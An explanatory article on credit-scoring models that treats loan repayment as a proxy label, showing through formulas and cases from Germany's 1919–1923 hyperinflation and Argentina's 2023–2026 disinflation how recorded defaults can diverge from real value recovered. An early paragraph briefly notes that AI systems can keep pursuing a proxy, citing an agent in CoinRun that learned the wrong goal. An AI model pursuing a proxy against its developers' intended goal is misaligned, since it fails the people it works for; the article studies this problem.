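# Learned objectives when the economy changes: loan repayment as a training label under hyperinflation and currency collapse

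## How a lending model takes its goal from repayment records

Credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a loan. Lenders train these models on records of past loans, so the models learn to predict what the records contain, which is usually whether each borrower paid on time in the currency of the contract. While inflation stays low and steady, that record is a good guide to what a lender cares about, because a borrower who pays in full with interest returns at least the purchasing power the lender gave up. Hyperinflation, a currency collapse, a sudden fall in inflation or a legal payment holiday can make the record a less reliable guide. Under hyperinflation, for example, a borrower may repay every unit owed but return only a fraction of what the loan was worth, and the record will still show a loan in good standing.

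More generally, machine learning developers often cannot train a system on the thing they want, so they train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. The system can then go on pursuing the proxy even when the proxy no longer matches what the developers want. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct training signal, as an agent did in the video game CoinRun. Lending is useful for studying this problem because the proxy and the goal are both amounts of money, so the difference between them can be calculated.

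### Building a credit score

Retail stores and finance companies began scoring borrowers in the late 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Scores are still central to American mortgage lending. In April 2026, the Federal Housing Administration joined the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in bringing in two new scoring models, their first in decades, according to *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026), a release from the US housing-finance regulator, FHFA.

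A model builder chooses two dates. The input, X, is information about the borrower on the earlier date, such as income, existing debts and past arrears. The label, Y, is the outcome recorded by the later date, which the model learns to predict. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes this procedure for the best-known American credit score. FICO takes two snapshots of the same credit file 24 months apart, computes the predictive variables from the earlier one, and classifies people as good or bad payers by how they paid in between.

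Most lenders define "bad" in nearly the same way. Y equals 1 if, within a set period, the borrower falls 90 days or more behind or suffers something worse, such as bankruptcy. Otherwise Y equals 0. Banks commonly use the same 90-day threshold to count non-performing loans, meaning loans in serious arrears. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 307,000 retail borrowers at the Danish lender Nykredit. The label is 1 if any of several events occurred in the next 12 months, including being more than 90 days late, bankruptcy, a write-off, or a restructuring that cost the lender at least 1% of the loan's present value.

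The builder then fits a formula that turns X into a probability. Brunholm and colleagues call logistic regression the industry standard. It sets

log [p / (1 − p)] = α + βX,

where p is the probability of default, β holds a weight for each piece of borrower information, and the intercept α sets the overall level of risk. A typical model uses eight to fifteen pieces of information, the Federal Reserve reported, and by a traditional rule of thumb the builder needs at least 1,500 defaults in the sample. The last step is a cut-off. Each lender decides for itself which scores are good enough. The report's figures show why the scores are worth having: about 40% of new accounts went bad among people with FICO scores below 520, and fewer than 1% among people at 760 or above.

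More powerful models have not changed the label much. *LendNova* (2026) presents a credit-risk system built on language models and trained to predict a charge-off (the lender writes the debt off as a loss) or a 90-day delinquency within 18 months of the borrower opening a credit card. Such a system may predict that outcome better than a logistic regression does.

The label also exists only for people who had credit to repay. FICO could classify later repayment for just 18.8% of the consumers it studied who had debts in collection or adverse public records but no earlier credit account. So the records cover only the loans that lenders were willing to make, on the terms of the time.

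### The outcome the lender wants

A "not 90 days late" entry stands in for the outcome a lender wants. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) treat the default label as an operational proxy for credit risk in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, an audit of loans from the American platform LendingClub. The intended outcome, written U from here on, is what the lender wants the label to stand for, here the real value recovered from the loan.

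Lenders train on Y in large part because it is convenient. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what to predict. They tried to satisfy five criteria: validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. Some switched to another target when the original proved too hard to predict. None of them worked in lending, but the 90-day label would do well on every criterion except, in some economies, validity.

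A nominal value is an amount in currency units, and a real value is the same amount adjusted for the change in prices. Take a loan that the borrower repays in one payment after a year. If i is the interest rate and π is inflation over that year, each unit lent brings back 1 + i in currency, and its real value is

(1 + i) / (1 + π).

*Disinflation Faster Than Expected* (Mermelstein, 2026), a study of household credit in Argentina, uses this formula for the burden on the borrower. The same quantity is the lender's recovery. Suppose a borrower takes a loan of 100 at 60% interest and owes 160 at the end of the year. Suppose also that a borrower who pays only half never pays the rest, and so ends up more than 90 days late.

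| Inflation over the year | Amount paid | Label | Real value recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 160 | repaid | 123 |
| 30% | 80 | defaulted | 62 |
| 60% | 160 | repaid | 100 |
| 200% | 160 | repaid | 53 |
| 200% | 80 | defaulted | 27 |

The label works within any one year, because the borrower who repays returns twice as much as the one who defaults, but it fails across years. The default under 30% inflation is worth 62, more than the full repayment under 200% inflation, which is worth 53. With these numbers, the order reverses once inflation for the repaid loan passes 160%.

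Mermelstein calculates the real returns on hypothetical one-year personal loans made at the rates Argentine banks were charging. A loan from June 2022 at 60.3% lost about 24% of its real value by the time it fell due, and one from September 2024 at 68.6% gained about 29%. If both borrowers paid, both loans would be recorded as "repaid". Because the interest rates are similar, nearly all the difference in real returns comes from inflation, which, calculated from the formula, was roughly 112% over the first loan's term and 30% over the second's.

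High inflation does not by itself ruin a lender who sees it coming. To recover 123 under 200% inflation, the lender in the example would have had to charge about 269%. The damage comes from the part that nobody priced in. If πᵉ is the inflation that both sides expected when they signed, the real value differs from the expected one by

(1 + i) × [1/(1 + π) − 1/(1 + πᵉ)],

which is negative when inflation turns out higher than expected and positive when it turns out lower. Lenders lose in the former case. In the latter they gain on paper, provided the borrower can still carry a debt that has become heavier than either side planned.

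A related measure is the ex-post real rate, the interest rate after subtracting the inflation that actually occurred. Mermelstein computes it as a plain difference, i − π, which is close to the exact figure when inflation is low but far from it when inflation is high. In the 200% case the difference is −140 percentage points, although the lender has lost 47% of the loan's value and could never lose more than 100%. A very large negative real rate computed this way therefore indicates the direction in which value moved, not the percentage lost.

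Most consumer loans are repaid in monthly instalments, so each payment has to be adjusted for inflation separately. If cₜ is the payment in month t and Pₜ the price level in that month, the real value recovered is the sum of cₜ × P₀/Pₜ. Early instalments lose less value than late ones, so the lender loses less than it would on a single payment at the end. Late payment increases the loss. A borrower who pays the whole 160 but is 89 days late has not defaulted under a 90-day rule. At 30% annual inflation, the lender loses about 6% of the payment's value to the delay. At 200%, it loses about 23%, and the real value recovered falls from 53 to 41.

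The real value recovered also differs from the lender's profit, because a bank whose own deposits are shrinking in real terms passes part of the loss on to its depositors. The repayment label can diverge from the return even without unusual inflation. *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020) compares credit scoring, which predicts default, with profit scoring, which predicts the rate of return, and finds that some defaulted loans earned more than loans repaid in full. A borrower who pays a high rate for years and then defaults can earn the lender more than one who fully repays a low-rate loan. Such loans are exceptions in a stable economy, but an inflation shock lowers the real return on every fixed-rate loan in the portfolio at once.

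### Ranking, calibration and kinds of shift

Lenders judge a scoring model mainly by its ranking and its calibration. AUROC measures ranking as the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual default rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 5% of the borrowers assigned a 5% risk default.

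A model can rank borrowers well but be poorly calibrated. If it assigns three groups risks of 2%, 5% and 10%, and they default at 4%, 10% and 20%, the order is right but every probability is half what it should be. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states the general result that rescaling the probabilities without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. Poor calibration is therefore fairly easy to repair after training, unlike poor ranking.

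Both measures can change when the population or the economy changes. The standard terms for these population and economic shifts depend on which part of the joint distribution of X and Y changes. P₀ denotes probabilities in the training period, and P₁ denotes probabilities later.

- Covariate shift: P₁(X) ≠ P₀(X), while P₁(Y | X) = P₀(Y | X). Different people apply, but people with the same information default as often as before.
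- Prior shift: P₁(Y) ≠ P₀(Y), while P₁(X | Y) = P₀(X | Y). Defaults become more or less common, but defaulters as a group look the same as before, and so do non-defaulters.
- Concept drift: P₁(Y | X) ≠ P₀(Y | X). People with the same information now default at a different rate.

*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the macroeconomy or in loan policy as the common example of concept drift in lending. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens* that the types of shift rarely occur in isolation. Prior shift and concept drift also overlap by definition. By Bayes' theorem, prior shift multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor, so P(Y | X) changes as well. If the overall default rate goes from 5% to 10%, the factor is about 2.1, so a borrower with a 2% chance of default moves to about 4%, and one with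 a 20% chance moves to about 35%.

If every borrower's odds of default change by the same factor, only the intercept of a logistic regression changes. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to correct for this using only the new default rate. It also describes concept drift as hard to adapt to in general, because the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has changed in an unknown way.

Anyone who monitors only AUROC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks borrowers, can miss a large rise in defaults. AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed among defaulters and among non-defaulters, so it stays the same under pure prior shift, where the default rate changes but those distributions do not. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) reports a calculation on 200,000 loans that holds the spread of scores constant and moves the intercept from −1.22 to +0.51. This raises the default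 risk of a borrower with a score of zero from about 23% to about 62%, but changes the best attainable AUROC by only 0.0034.

Calibration would register it. But analysts compute calibration from the label, as they do AUROC, and so it too stops at Y.

### Three changes that the records can confuse

A recording rule turns a borrower's complete payment history, with every amount and date, into a yes-or-no label for whether the borrower was 90 days late. The real value recovered depends on the same history and on prices. The payment history, the recording rule and prices can all change. Label instability is a change in what the label records or in how well it tracks the intended outcome, so it covers changes in the recording rule and in prices, but not changes in how borrowers pay.

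Borrowers' repayment behavior may change. When inflation falls, a fixed monthly payment becomes harder to afford, some people stop paying, and P(Y | X), the probability of default for borrowers with the same characteristics, rises. The label still records the same thing, but the model is out of date, so retraining it on recent loans is sensible. The Federal Reserve's report said that models were usually re-estimated every couple of years, and sooner after volatile periods. It added that American models had proved robust over differing economic conditions, though these did not include hyperinflation.

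The rule for recording defaults can change while borrowers pay exactly as before. Under the Basel framework, the international standard for bank capital, a borrower is in default when more than 90 days past due or unlikely to pay. For retail and public-sector loans, national supervisors can extend the 90-day limit to as many as 180 days. Suppose 70 borrowers in a thousand run past 90 days and 40 of those run past 180. Moving the limit to 180 days cuts the recorded default rate from 7% to 4% without one additional payment. Payment deferrals and "re-ageing", in which a bank resets the count of days late, can have the same effect. The framework requires banks to have written policies for both and to apply them consistently over time.

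An analyst can't tell from borrower characteristics (X) and recorded defaults (Y) alone whether the lender changed its definition of default or borrowers changed their behaviour, because both change P(Y | X). The two changes can also cancel out. Suppose a lender with 1,000 borrowers and a recorded default rate of 7% raises its default threshold to 180 days late during a recession. If the recession pushes 70 borrowers past 180 days instead of 40, the recorded rate stays at 7% and the portfolio looks steady. To detect what changed, the analyst needs the lender's rules or the underlying payment dates.

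The value of a repayment may change instead. If prices triple while borrowers pay as before and the rule stays the same, P(U | X, Y) changes. This is the distribution of real value among borrowers with the same information and the same label. Only this one of the three changes can leave P(X, Y) unchanged.

### Why monitoring of X and Y can miss a change in value

A lender makes a thousand loans like the one in the table in each of two years. Each year, 950 borrowers pay in full and 50 pay half, and the same kinds of people fall into each group. The lender lends 100,000 and collects 156,000. With 30% inflation, the repayments are worth 120,000 in real terms, a gain of 20%. With 200% inflation, they are worth 52,000, a loss of 48%. The default rate is 5% in both years, and AUROC and calibration are also identical.

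The general argument is short. The full distribution factors as

P(X, Y, U) = P(X, Y) × P(U | X, Y).

The distribution of any monitoring statistic computed from X and Y alone depends only on P(X, Y). If two regimes (lasting sets of economic and legal conditions) have the same P(X, Y) and differ only in P(U | X, Y), the statistic has the same distribution in both. An alarm based on it will therefore go off in the ruinous regime exactly as often as it goes off by mistake in the healthy one, and collecting more data on X and Y or using a better test on them won't change this.

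Tightening the cut-off does not help either. Under 30% inflation, the lender in the example recovers at least the original 100 on average from any borrower whose default risk is below 37.5%. Under 200% inflation, even a borrower certain to repay returns only 53, so no cut-off would let the lender recover the original 100.

In a real economy, the joint distribution of borrower data and repayment, P(X, Y), would not stay fixed while prices tripled. Wages and balances would rise, and standard monitoring is designed to detect such changes. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) uses a typical set of tools, including the population stability index, which compares a variable's distribution among borrowers in two periods. The study counts a value above 0.25 as meaningful drift. The index for income measured in a collapsing currency would very probably exceed that threshold.

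The objection is right that a change in X will often trigger an alarm, though much depends on how the lender has built X. In Brunholm and colleagues' model, available funds is a sum of money, so it will grow with prices. The utilization rate is the amount drawn divided by the credit limit, so it doesn't change if both triple. Building a model mostly from ratios is otherwise good practice, but here it could delay the alarm. An alarm about X also gives no information about U. A lender would naturally respond by retraining on recent loans, which fits the new P(Y | X) more closely but doesn't change the target. If borrowers find their debts easier to pay because inflation is eroding the debts' real value, the retrained model will show a fall in credit risk.

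In *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026) study settings where past periods supply both a proxy and the outcome of interest, but the current period supplies only the proxy. They estimate how far the two diverged in the past and widen the margin of error to match. They acknowledge that strict guarantees can be unattainable without further assumptions if the divergence can vary arbitrarily from one period to the next. A lender whose records cover twenty years of low inflation would estimate a small, steady divergence, and would still be using a narrow margin of error when the currency collapsed.

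The solution is to observe U. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for checking proxies at the technology company Meta, requires data on both outcomes before a proxy can be validated. With such data, teams rejected every candidate proxy in two of the six applications described. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates goals that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from goals that practical barriers keep people from measuring. Real value recovered is mostly the second kind, because a lender already has the date and amount of every payment and can adjust for inflation with a price index, provided the index has not been manipulated.

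Bank regulation partly addresses this problem. The BIS text requires banks to measure loss as economic loss, including the effect of discounting, and not to rely on the accounting figure alone. This standard applies to loss given default, the share of a loan lost once the borrower has defaulted, so the calculation leaves out any loan repaid in full and on schedule, however little the money was worth when it arrived. The same rules require a bank to show that the economic conditions behind its data are relevant to current and foreseeable conditions. That is the right requirement, but to meet it a bank must make a judgement about the economy that it cannot get from any statistic on X and Y.

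Timing is the harder obstacle, because a lender learns the real value of a one-year loan only when the year is over. If the currency collapses during that year, the lender will have spent the year approving new loans using a model trained on the old label.

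## Germany, 1919–1923: fewer bankruptcies as debts lost their value

The German mark collapsed over the five years after the First World War, and for most of that time German companies looked increasingly creditworthy. The mark fell from 4.2 to the dollar on the eve of the war to 4.2 trillion in November 1923, according to *Inflating Away the Debt* (2023), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Over the same period, the number of bankruptcies fell to historic lows. German lenders had no scoring models in 1919, but the records such a model would have learned from survive, and economists have recently digitised them.

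In the first phase of the inflation, from November 1918 to June 1922, prices rose thirtyfold, which few people had expected. Foreign speculators were betting that the mark would recover, and forward exchange rates, which traders agree in advance for a later date, also implied a recovery. The second phase, the hyperinflation proper, ran from July 1922 to November 1923, with prices rising by more than 50% a month. Only at the start of this phase did forward rates begin to imply that the mark would fall.

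### Bankruptcies and inflation, quarter by quarter

*The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper-)Inflation*, by Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues (2024), is the main study of how this affected borrowers. They digitised balance sheets and employment figures for about 700 non-financial joint-stock companies from an investors' manual, *Saling's Börsen-Jahrbuch*. They also compared the national statistical office's quarterly bankruptcy counts with inflation over the preceding four quarters.

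Bankruptcies fell as inflation rose, steeply at first and then hardly at all, and most of the fall came before the hyperinflation. In an earlier version of the study, *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German Hyperinflation*, Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues (2023) found that once annual inflation passed about 500%, further increases reduced bankruptcies only weakly. They attribute the pattern to firms owing fixed sums in marks, which became easier to pay as prices and revenues rose, until the old debts were too small to bankrupt a firm.

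Wages and prices changed during the inflation, but a loan contract signed in 1918 had no mechanism for resetting the amount owed. When inflation was near zero, German employers and unions reset wages about every nine months. They did so every 60 days once inflation passed 100% a year, and every 30 days or less once it passed 200%.

If this account is right, the firms that owed most at the start should have gained most. The paper tests this by sorting firms by their ratio of liabilities to assets in 1918–1919 and comparing how each group changed over the following years (difference-in-differences). The 2023 version reports that a firm whose ratio was 10 percentage points higher had 3.5% higher employment during the inflation. Interest took up a shrinking share of the heavily indebted firms' costs, and they spent more on wages and raw materials. Both effects were strongest where much of the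 debt was long-term, as expected, because a lender can reprice a three-month loan much sooner than a twenty-year bond. Shareholders in general did very badly in these years, but those of heavily indebted firms earned 10–13% a year more than those of lightly indebted ones, after adjusting for risk.

The 700 firms were large enough to appear in an investors' manual, so the results may not apply to shopkeepers or households. The bankruptcy counts cover firms in general, but they are national totals for about twenty quarters in one country. The link between inflation and defaults also seems to exist outside hyperinflations. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite work by Bhamra and co-authors that finds low default rates when inflation was high in American data since 1970.

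### How much debt the inflation erased

Brunnermeier and colleagues use a short formula for the size of the transfer from lenders to a firm. Let D be the firm's debts and E its equity, the part of the firm that belongs to its owners, so that its assets are worth D + E. Let π be the total rise in prices over the period. The debt stays the same in marks, so its real value falls from D to D/(1 + π), the same adjustment that gives the real value of a repayment. The difference is D × π/(1 + π). As a share of the firm's assets, the eroded debt is therefore

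D/(D + E) × π/(1 + π).

The first term measures how exposed the firm was. The second is 0 when prices are stable and approaches 1 as money becomes worthless.

The average firm in the study had liabilities equal to 43% of its assets. A thirtyfold rise means prices end at 30 times their starting level, so 1 + π is 30 and π is 29. Inflation eroded debt worth 0.43 × 29/30, or 41.6% of assets, leaving debt worth 1.4% of assets.

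The second term also explains why the bankruptcy curve bends. A doubling of prices erases debt worth 21.5% of the average firm's assets. A tenfold rise erases 38.7%, and a further threefold rise adds less than three percentage points. From mid-1922 to the end of 1923, the price of a dollar in marks rose more than ten-billionfold, but this could erase at most the remaining debt, worth 1.4% of assets. So the forward market began to signal trouble only after lenders had lost about 97% of the value of loans made at the end of the war.

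Firms with different debts at the outset fared very differently:

| Liabilities at the start (% of assets) | Debt eroded by June 1922 (% of assets) | Debt left (% of assets) | Rise in real equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 11% |
| 43 | 41.6 | 1.4 | 73% |
| 70 | 67.7 | 2.3 | 226% |

These are upper bounds. The calculation assumes that everything the firm owned kept its real value, which is reasonable for a factory or a stock of coal but wrong for cash and unpaid invoices. It also assumes a fixed interest rate and no new borrowing. A firm that owed dollars would have gained nothing, because its debt in marks would have risen with the exchange rate.

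A lender who made a 100-mark loan in November 1918 and was repaid in full in June 1922 got back a little over 3 marks in 1918 purchasing power, plus interest that was also losing value. The lender would have recovered about three times as much from a firm that went bankrupt within weeks of borrowing and paid its creditors only a tenth of what it owed. According to the study, borrowers also repaid loans ahead of schedule in 1922, which would ordinarily count as one of the best outcomes in a credit file.

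### What a default model would have learned

Suppose a German bank had trained a logistic regression on pre-war records of company loans, with "bankrupt within two years" as the label and the ratio of liabilities to assets among the inputs. The model would very probably have given this ratio a positive weight, meaning that more debt predicts more bankruptcies. A firm whose debts equal 70% of its assets becomes insolvent if those assets lose more than 30% of their value, while a firm whose debts equal 10% can survive a loss of almost 90%.

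Retraining the model on firms observed at the end of 1918 and followed through the inflation should shrink its weight on debt towards zero. By June 1922, the firm that began with debts equal to 70% of its assets could have lost more than 97% of its assets before its old debts exceeded what was left, and the firm that began with 10% could have lost more than 99%. Neither firm is therefore likely to fail because of what it owed in 1918.

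The relationship between debt and bankruptcy might even turn negative. Heavily indebted firms took on more workers and their equity rose relative to that of other firms, and growing firms tend not to go bankrupt. Their lower bankruptcy risk is an inference, because the bankruptcy counts are not broken down by how much each firm owed. The study directly supports the reversal for a model trained to predict employment or relative share returns, because debt was an advantage for both.

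This was concept drift, and a bank that monitored its model would have noticed it. The old model would have predicted too many bankruptcies. It would probably also have ranked firms less accurately, because high debt, one of its main warning signs, no longer predicted bankruptcy. Correcting the intercept for the new default rate would have fixed the overprediction but not the ranking, because the weight on debt also needed to change. However, the bank would have seen these errors alongside good news, since borrowers were defaulting less than predicted. Retraining would have produced an accurate model that forecast very few bankruptcies among indebted firms.

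A bank that followed such a model would have lent more marks at fixed rates to the firms that stood to gain most from repaying in worthless ones. The new weight would also have failed once the currency was stable, because inflation would no longer have shrunk the debt of a firm that borrowed 70% of its assets in 1924. When inflation falls unexpectedly, the effect reverses and fixed-rate debts become harder to repay, as later happened in Argentina.

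### Could the boom explain it?

Germany's economy was growing strongly while bankruptcies fell, and firms seldom fail in a boom. Liberty Street Economics reports that real output per head rose by 20% between 1919 and 1922, while output in other major economies declined. Unemployment stayed low until the last months of 1922. If prosperity alone kept firms solvent, lenders could learn something true and useful about their borrowers from the repayment records of those years.

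The two explanations predict different outcomes for 1923. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, the country's industrial centre, in January. Output fell sharply over the year, and unemployment reached nearly 30%. Under the boom theory, bankruptcies should have surged. They stayed at historically low levels, as the debt theory predicts, because firms had almost no old debt left to default on.

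A general boom lifts all firms, so it does not explain why indebted firms did better than the rest. Brunnermeier and colleagues found that they did better even when compared with firms in the same industry in the same year, so the difference was not due to indebted firms belonging to industries that do especially well in good times. They also found that firms with high debt in 1919 were no more sensitive to the business cycle in other periods.

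The boom may still have contributed to the earlier fall in bankruptcies, which was steepest while output was growing. The 1923 figures show only that bankruptcies could then stay low without a boom. Some firms that missed payments in 1923 may also never have entered the bankruptcy statistics, because lenders had little reason to sue over a sum that would not cover the lawyer's fee. If so, inflation also improved the record by discouraging lawsuits, which made the label even less informative.

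If the debt theory is right, defaults can be a misleading measure of economic health. A credit analyst who saw only the bankruptcy figures would have judged 1923 one of the safest years on record to lend to German industry.

### Balance sheets in paper marks

Inflation also distorted the inputs. A model of company default relies on the balance sheet, and by 1922 a German balance sheet added together marks from different years, which had very different purchasing power. Firms recorded a factory at roughly what they had paid for it, in the marks of the year they bought it, but recorded a new loan in current marks. As Brunnermeier and colleagues point out, accounts in paper marks therefore overstated how indebted firms were.

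A hypothetical firm has no debts and owns a factory that it bought for 100,000 marks at the end of 1918. In June 1922 it borrows 100,000 marks to buy coal. Its books show assets of 200,000 marks and liabilities of 100,000, so its ratio of liabilities to assets is 50%. At June 1922 prices, and ignoring wear, the factory is worth 3 million marks, so the true ratio is about 3%.

This ratio moved sharply in the wrong direction, unlike a utilization rate, whose two parts can rise together with prices. A model trained on such accounts would have seen many firms with apparently heavy debts and almost no bankruptcies. It would have learned to treat debt as harmless even if the debts of 1918 had kept their full value. The erosion of old debts and the distortion of new accounts would both have lowered the weight on debt, and the bankruptcy label would not have helped anyone tell the two effects apart.

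The study avoids most of this problem by sorting firms on their 1918–1919 accounts, which predate the worst distortion, and by following outcomes that do not depend on bookkeeping, such as employment and share returns. From January 1924 the law required firms to draw up new opening balance sheets in gold marks, a unit with the mark's pre-war gold value. Revaluing every asset and debt in a single stable unit made company accounts usable again.

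According to the 2023 version of the study, the average firm's ratio of liabilities to assets had fallen by about 25 percentage points, or 60%, since the start of the inflation. That leaves a ratio of roughly 17%, well above the 1.4% that the formula gives. The formula covers only the debts firms had at the outset, but firms kept borrowing, and some of their debt was in foreign currency or on other terms that inflation could not erode.

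The restatement would have caused a separate break in a scoring model's input data. The same firm, with the same factory and creditors, could report a ratio of 50% in December 1923 and 3% in January 1924. A weight learned from ratios reported before the restatement could not sensibly be applied to those reported after it.

### Loans reopened after repayment

German law held that a mark was a mark, so a debtor could repay a loan by handing over the number of marks in the contract. Courts began to abandon that rule in 1923. In May, a cable from Berlin printed as *German Finance* reported that the high court at Darmstadt had ruled that a lender did not have to accept paper marks for a mortgage made in gold marks. The cable called the decision a blow to the basis of the whole currency system.

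The country's supreme civil court, the Reichsgericht, followed on 28 November 1923, days after the mark had been stabilised. The case, *RGZ 107, 78* (1923), concerned a prewar mortgage of 13,000 marks on land in Lüderitzbucht, in the former colony of German South-West Africa. The debt fell due in April 1920. The landowner transferred 18,980 marks to cover principal and overdue interest and asked the lender to give up the mortgage deed, but the lender refused. The cost of living had risen about tenfold by then, so the payment was worth about 1,900 prewar marks, or about 15% of the principal alone.

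Two lower courts sided with the landowner. The Reichsgericht reversed them, relying on paragraph 242 of the civil code, which requires debtors to perform their obligations in good faith. The judges reasoned that parliament had made banknotes legal tender at face value on the justified assumption that notes were worth as much as hard money. Nobody had foreseen a collapse on this scale, and good faith had to prevail where the two rules conflicted. A borrower normally promises to repay "in money of the same value". In credit-modelling terms, the judges treated the face amount as a proxy and restored the intended outcome when it failed.

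The judges declined to set a rate. They left lower courts to weigh each case, looking mainly at how far the land had risen in value but also at the debtor's means, the taxes on the property and any rent controls. They also left open how much the landowner in Lüderitzbucht owed, and sent the case back to the appeal court to decide whether the mark had already fallen far enough in the spring of 1920.

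With millions of old debts outstanding, the government wanted a uniform rule, and it issued one in the Third Emergency Tax Decree of 14 February 1924 (Reichstagsprotokolle, *Steuernotverordnungen*). Deputies soon moved to amend or repeal the decree. The same source, an index to the German parliament's proceedings, also lists an interim order on revaluation of 4 December 1924, a bill on old money debts from the deputies Best and Steiniger, and the bill for the Revaluation Law, with an annex of conversion figures. Parliament settled the matter in two laws of 16 July 1925, which are the subject of the legal commentary *Das Aufwertungsrecht nach den Aufwertungsgesetzen und nach allgemeinem bürgerlichen Rechte* (1926). One law dealt with mortgages and other private claims, and the other with government bonds.

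The rates for private claims were percentages of the debt's value in gold marks. For a claim the lender acquired before 1918, that value was the face amount. For later claims, officials converted the face amount to gold marks at the mark's value on the date of acquisition.

| Claim | Decree of February 1924 | Law of July 1925 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 15% | 25% |
| Industrial bonds | 15% | 15%, plus a 10% profit-sharing right for holders since before 1 July 1920 |
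| Savings-bank deposits | no fixed rate | at least 12.5% |

The 1925 law did not revalue ordinary bank balances or current accounts. Borrowers generally did not have to repay revalued mortgage principal until 1932.

The law also reached loans that borrowers had already paid off. Mortgage lenders who had accepted paper marks while expressly reserving further rights could claim revaluation no matter when they were paid. Those who had accepted without reservation could claim only if they were paid on or after 15 June 1922, almost exactly the end of the first phase of the inflation, after prices had risen thirtyfold.

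Two lenders who each made a 10,000-mark mortgage loan in 1913 could fare very differently if both accepted repayment at face value without reservation, one at the start of June 1922 and the other three months later. Prices had multiplied by 2.4 during the war and then by 30, so the first lender would have received the equivalent of about 140 pre-war marks, with no further claim. The second would have received much less at the time but gained a claim to about 2,500 gold marks in 1925. Both loans would have been labelled "repaid" at the end of 1922, but a new recording rule would have overturned the second loan's label three years later, long after the usual 12- or 24-month window had closed. Nothing about either borrower in 1913 could have predicted the difference. In 1926, German lawyers were still arguing about how far revaluation could apply to contracts that both sides had thought were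 finished.

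## Argentina, 2023–2026: more defaults as inflation fell

Argentina's repayment records got worse once the peso began to lose value more slowly, whereas Germany's had improved while the mark was losing its value. In December 2023, a new government took office and devalued the peso, and prices rose 25% that month. By June 2025, monthly inflation had fallen to 1.7%. The share of household bank lending more than 90 days late rose from 2.8% in December 2023 to 12.1% in April 2026, and it had not yet peaked.

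Argentina's central bank, the BCRA, publishes arrears figures every month. The table uses figures from the BCRA's *Informe sobre Bancos / Abril de 2026* (2026). Earlier and later figures from the same series come from Punto Biz's *La mora bancaria frenó su escalada, a cuánto bajó en septiembre* (2026), Perfil's *La mora de las familias volvió a bajar en septiembre* (2026) and La Arena's *La mora de las familias tuvo una leve baja* (2026).

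| Month | Household bank loans in arrears | Company bank loans in arrears |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| April 2025 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| September 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| April 2026 | 12.1% | 3.3% |
| July 2026 | 12.9% | 3.6% |
| September 2026 | 12.2% | 3.8% |

By April 2025, sixteen months after inflation peaked, household arrears had risen by less than one percentage point and company arrears had fallen, so a bank checking its default rate would have seen little wrong. Most of the rise came over the following year. Household arrears then reached their highest level since the aftermath of Argentina's 2001 crisis, when they peaked at 32.7% in September 2003, according to CEPA's *Endeudamiento y mora en familias y empresas Agosto 2026* (2026).

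These figures cover only banks. Finance companies, digital wallets and store cards also lend to households, and their arrears rates are much higher. Banco Provincia's *Semana Económica 920* (2026) put arrears at 24.6% for non-bank lenders at the end of 2025, compared with 8.8% for banks in November and 13% for the two combined. These rates imply that non-bank lenders held about a quarter of household debt.

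Reports that combine the two groups of lenders therefore give higher figures. MercoPress' *Argentine household arrears reach 17.5% and the government rules out intervening* (2026) cites a study of both groups that found 17.5% of debt in arrears in June 2026, while BCRA's *Informe sobre Bancos / Junio de 2026* (2026) gives 12.8% for banks in the same month. The study also counted 5.3 million people more than 90 days behind, about 26% of everyone with a loan. They held only 17.5% of the debt, so on average they owed less than borrowers as a whole.

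### Debts that cost more than expected

Mermelstein, an economist at the Universidad del CEMA in Buenos Aires, attributes the rise in defaults mainly to inflation falling faster than people had expected when they borrowed. The borrower's unexpected burden equals the lender's unexpected gain, (1 + i) × [1/(1 + π) − 1/(1 + πᵉ)], where i is the nominal interest rate, π is actual inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation.

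In March 2024, the interest rate on personal loans was 125.5% a year and people expected 100% inflation. Someone who borrowed 100 pesos would owe 225.5 pesos a year later and could expect that repayment to be worth about 113 pesos in March 2024 money. Inflation turned out to be about 53%, so the repayment was worth about 148 pesos, 35 more than expected.

A high contract rate makes a loan's real burden more sensitive to inflation. With contract rate i and inflation π, if inflation comes in slightly lower, the real value owed per peso borrowed rises by (1 + i)/(1 + π)² for each unit of the difference, so a loan at 120% is more exposed than one at 60%. Lenders charge the highest rates when inflation is high, so disinflation adds most to the real burden of loans made just before it.

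The same calculation for four of Mermelstein's hypothetical loans gives:

| Loan made | Interest rate | Expected inflation | Expected real repayment per 100 lent | Actual real repayment per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 104.6% | 100% | 102 | 53 |
| November 2023 | 135.6% | 100% | 118 | 90 |
| December 2023 | 139.6% | 150% | 96 | 112 |
| March 2024 | 125.5% | 100% | 113 | 148 |

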